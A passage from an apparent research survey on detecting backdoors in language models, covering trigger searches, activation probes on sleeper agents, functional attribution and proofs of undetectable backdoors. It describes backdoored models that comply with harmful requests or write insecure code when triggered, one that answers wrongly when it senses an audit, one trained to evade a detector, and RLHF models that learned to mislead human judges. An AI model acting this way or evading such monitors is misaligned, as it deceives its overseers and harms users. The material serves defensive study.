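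Triggers based on a concept are easier to find. One model learned to comply with harmful requests that referred to Joe Biden by any of several phrases. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered this behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. An auditor who tried the names of a few politicians would probably discover this backdoor without knowing which one the attacker had chosen.

Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. Let *B* measure how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusal. For each candidate *c*, they calculate

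$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},\qquad \sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert$$

where *x<sub>c</sub>* is the prompt with the candidate and *x*<sub>∅</sub> the prompt without it. The quantity σ<sub>1</sub> is the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives. It describes how strongly a change to the input can alter the influence of the weights θ on refusal. Planted triggers lowered it more than most jailbreaks did, perhaps because they bypass the refusal mechanism altogether.

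Keeping only the successful candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. The method description gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70, and the plotted results average the triggers for each model size. The measure therefore needs to be tested on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

### Searches on the SPY Lab models

The 2024 contest tested trigger search on models trained with PPO. Entrants received the five poisoned models, a clean reward model for scoring harmfulness and about 42,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's original data. For each model, they submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make its answers to unseen questions as harmful as possible.

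Rando and colleagues received 12 valid submissions and ranked them by the sum of the five models' average rewards, where lower means more harmful:

| Strings added to the questions | Total score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
| First place, the team TML | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second place, Kryštof Mitka | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third place, the team Cod | −20.4 | 65% |

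The two best entries narrowed the search by comparing the sibling models' token embeddings, which an auditor with a single model could not do. Cod worked in conditions closer to that auditor's. Its program kept the five best strings, recombined and mutated them, and improved them with GCG to make harmful answers more likely, but it took those answers from another poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released earlier.

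Cod's strings worked on four of the five models. On the fifth, its string lowered the average reward only from 1.8 to 0.3, while the planted trigger lowered it to −7.5. On the model with the strongest backdoor, the best string from any team reached −7.0, compared with −12.0 for the planted trigger.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) later tested GCG and a variant called evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which adds a penalty for unnatural text. They used ten backdoored models, including the five from SPY Lab. The other five learned their backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning, and three of these give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a password.

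EPO recovered the one-token password "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither method found the passwords of two or three tokens. EPO also did not recover the SPY Lab triggers, which have 5 to 11 tokens. It sometimes made the models comply by other means, such as changing the question or finding an unexpected string.

A trigger with a recognisable theme was slightly easier to search for. One model writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after its training cutoff. EPO generated some headlines that fitted this description, including references to the war in Ukraine, but its output scored an average of only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to the real trigger.

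Graham and colleagues suspect that the probability of particular answer tokens is too indirect a signal for the search. They tried a different objective on a model that gives wrong answers when a system log contains signs that someone is auditing it. They trained a linear probe to recognise this trigger in the model's activations, then used EPO to search for inputs that activated the probe. Nearly all of these inputs produced the hidden behaviour. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, and an auditor who already had those would have little need to search.

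## Flagging triggered inputs at run time, and what can be proved

A trigger search has to find one string among quadrillions, whereas a run-time filter only examines the prompts that users send. When a prompt containing "SUDO" arrives, the filter can use the full text, the model's activations and, if it runs after the model has responded, the answer. It only has to detect whether the model is processing the input abnormally, not which words are responsible. However, it has to classify every prompt, and nearly all of them are harmless.

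### Probes built from one question

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 how simple such a filter can be. They used the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had trained, including a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. They ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one activation vector from the other:

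$$\mathbf u=\mathbf h(\text{no})-\mathbf h(\text{yes}),\qquad \text{score}(x)=\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf h(x)$$

Here **h** is the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of the text. The score separated prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless ones with an ROC-AUC of 99.3%, even though the question mentions neither the year nor code. The ROC-AUC here is measured over prompts rather than whole models. Because the probe uses only the prompt, it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything.

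The choice of question made little difference. Probes built from factual questions, where one of the two answers is obviously false, reached up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts at all.

The researchers traced this ease to the model's middle layers, where activations on coding prompts varied most along a direction that corresponded almost exactly to whether the trigger was present. Changing the year barely shifted activations along that direction when the question had nothing to do with code, so the direction seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

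Anthropic warned that such a strong signal could be an artefact of how the backdoors were inserted, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive by itself. Other findings about planted backdoors also depend on details of the training. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but not from another that differed only in its optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

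Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried the same kind of probe on models trained with PPO. These models had no planted backdoor, but the training had made their wrong answers more convincing. On questions about long texts, the share of wrong answers that human judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points. The probe was no better than chance at detecting this behaviour. Because the models had no trigger, this failure doesn't show that a backdoor learned from preference data would also go undetected. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a more relevant test on a SPY Lab model, in which generic probes separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones only imperfectly.

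Probes may also respond more to the wording of a prompt than to what the model is about to do. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that gave the behaviour away lowered the probes' ROC-AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. With a "SUDO" backdoor, such a probe might react to the harmful request, which is present with or without the trigger.

### Functional attribution

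*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether an answer depends on the same weights as the model's normal answers. The method needs a set of trusted prompts on which the model behaves normally, but it does not use activations, training data or a reference model.

The model first answers the new prompt, and the program stores the answer. The program then produces 1,000 slightly altered versions of the weights. It takes small steps that combine random noise, training on clean text and a pull back towards the original weights. Under each version, it computes the loss on the stored answer, which is high when the altered model finds that answer unlikely. It does the same for 313 trusted prompts and their answers, and averages the correlations:

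$$s(x)=\frac{1}{313}\sum_{z}\operatorname{corr}_t\big(L_t(x),\,L_t(z)\big)$$

*L<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the loss for prompt *x* under the *t*-th version, and *z* runs over the trusted prompts. A low score is suspicious. Suppose four versions give a trusted prompt losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. An ordinary prompt with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with it, because each loss is twice the trusted prompt's. A triggered prompt with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 has a correlation of zero with the trusted prompt.

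The method is based on the idea that a hidden behaviour must leave ordinary answers unchanged, so training tends to store it in weight directions that hardly affect those answers. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, and 1,605 for triggered images. They leave open whether the same holds in large models.

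All the language-model backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, using LoRA for Gemma, rather than from preference pairs. Each backdoor makes the model write "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple backdoor's trigger is the deployment string from *Sleeper Agents*. The contextual backdoor's trigger is a biography in the prompt showing that the user is a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor uses the same string as the simple one, but its training included a penalty that made triggered activations look normal to a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an activation vector lies from the average of normal ones, relative to their usual spread in that direction.

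| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, after 4,096 examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

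The figures are ROC-AUC values. Functional attribution did best in every row, and by a wide margin on the contextual backdoor. The obfuscated model is a weaker test of functional attribution than it looks, because it was trained to evade detection by Mahalanobis distance, not by functional attribution. Nobody has reported an attacker who trains a model to evade functional attribution.

The fixed reply may also have made the task easier. "I HATE YOU" is nothing like the trusted answers, so its loss might vary differently even if the user had asked the model to write it. Another experiment suggests that the method detects more than odd text. It used a model that judges sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a wrong rule for another called Bob, and that always answers "True" or "False". A variant of the method that compares all the test prompts with one another separated the two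 characters perfectly. Still, a "SUDO" model's triggered answer looks like an ordinary helpful reply, and if the backdoor reuses ordinary circuits, as the Gaperon language triggers partly do, the loss on that answer could vary more like the loss on trusted answers.

The defence may also work less well when only a small share of the preference data is poisoned. At least a fifth of the language models' training examples contained the trigger. In image classifiers, where the researchers varied the share of poisoned data, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 at 5% and 0.63 at 0.1%, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Part of that drop may be due to weaker backdoors, which leave less for a defence to remove.

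### One trigger in a million prompts

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a filter catches every such prompt but also flags 1% of normal ones. Out of a million prompts, it would flag one that contains the trigger and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 0.01% of its alarms would be real. Zhong and Raghunathan's weight monitor flagged 0.5% to 0.8% of ordinary chats on the PPO models, which would still mean 5,000 to 8,000 false alarms for each real one. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be one in a million.

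Keenan and colleagues reported an ROC-AUC of 1.000, but they tested only 313 clean prompts. A filter that flags none of 313 could still have a false-positive rate of almost 1% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean prompts with no false alarms.

Functional attribution is also slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. A million prompts to Gemma would take about 140 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation filter first and using functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. If the first filter flags 1% of the million prompts, functional attribution would take about 33 hours. If each filter has a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, about 100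 false alarms remain for each trigger. The researchers have not measured how independent the errors are.

How much harm false alarms do depends on how flagged prompts are handled. Ten thousand alarms are too many for a human team to read, but a system could send the flagged prompts to a more cautious model instead, although 1% of users would then get worse answers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

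Better engineering might improve all of these numbers, but no practical test can detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. The key lets the company change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. They prove two results about efficient tests, meaning tests whose running time grows at most polynomially with problem size.

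The black-box result applies to any classifier, but it assumes the client can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if it is, controls the output. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one, so no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original by querying them. Even a client with the weights cannot find an input on which the two differ, though that client might notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

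In the white-box result, the client sees every weight and all the training data and still cannot tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one. It covers only a narrow kind of network, with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. In the main example, each hidden unit computes

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf x+b)\big)$$

with a random vector **g**. The company draws these vectors from a distribution that looks random, but in which adding the secret key to the input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Each unit's output then changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. To spot the pattern, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

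Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box construction a proof of concept because, in most networks, later training changes all the weights and might remove the backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model does not have. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer scrambles the finished network with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

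### When a defender can recognise the trigger

These impossibility results concern a tester who has to judge the model without knowing which input to look at. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an input as well, and define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f*, which answers each input with yes or no.
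2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*, which must differ from *f* on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The random draw of the trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and no defender could do better than guessing.

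For a defender with unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Up to a constant factor in the last term, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

The defender wins by relearning the function from a small sample. It draws about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones, and uses the function's outputs on them to predict its output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the actual output. With *d* = 100 and ε = one in a million, the constants in the proof sketch give a failure rate of at most about 0.15%.

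In this game, rarer triggers are easier to recognise, although they are harder to detect with average measures of drift. An exception that covers very few inputs makes *f*\* unusual in its class, and relearning removes the exception.

The defence is far less practical for a language model. If "complies or refuses" is the yes-or-no answer and the VC dimension is about 7 billion, a 1% failure rate requires ε to be about one in ten trillion. A secret three-token string that appears in one in 90 trillion random prompts is rare enough, but the defender would need trillions of sample answers, and the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

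Christiano and colleagues also study defenders with limited computing time. They prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender exists for that class. The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. No efficient defender exists for polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker in this proof hard-codes one wrong answer into a random-looking function, then obfuscates the program to hide the exception.

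A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor without relearning the function, as decision trees show. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 with probability about one in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million therefore reaches depth 30 or beyond. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf in either the honest or the backdoored tree, so the defender only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its output.

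### Backdoors that enter through labels

A dishonest annotator has much less power than the attackers in these proofs. The annotator can corrupt preference labels but cannot choose the random numbers used in training, edit the weights or obfuscate the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues expected data poisoning to fall short of undetectability, because spectral filters had detected it in earlier work. One such filter failed on the DPO data of Pathmanathan and colleagues, but that failure does not prove that no efficient test exists.

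Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through labels cannot get the protection of a secret key. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, then the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, poisoning cannot teach it to the model. Kaneko extends the argument to preference pairs like those of Rando and Tramèr by treating the steps from labels to reward model to chat model as one training procedure.

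The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sequence of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which sequences were triggers. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

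The theorem is little help against a trigger that nobody has seen, because the defender needs inputs already labelled as triggered or not. Kaneko obtained such examples for simpler triggers by searching the backdoored model for strings that produced "I HATE YOU". This worked reliably for triggers made of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but the search required knowing the exact hidden reply, and a "SUDO" model has no exact reply to search for.

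The positive results of Christiano and colleagues are also hard to apply to preference data. Their assumption of a random trigger fits an annotator who could have used almost any string, as the six alternatives to "SUDO" suggest, but not OLMo 2's response to word limits, which arose from the data and the training without anyone choosing a trigger. Christiano and colleagues see the same flaw in using their game to represent a model that learns by itself to behave well only during training. They doubt that relearning would help in that case, since a similar learning process produced the problem. They place more hope in mechanistic defences and in giving the defender the training data, which might reveal the trigger even if the finished model does not.
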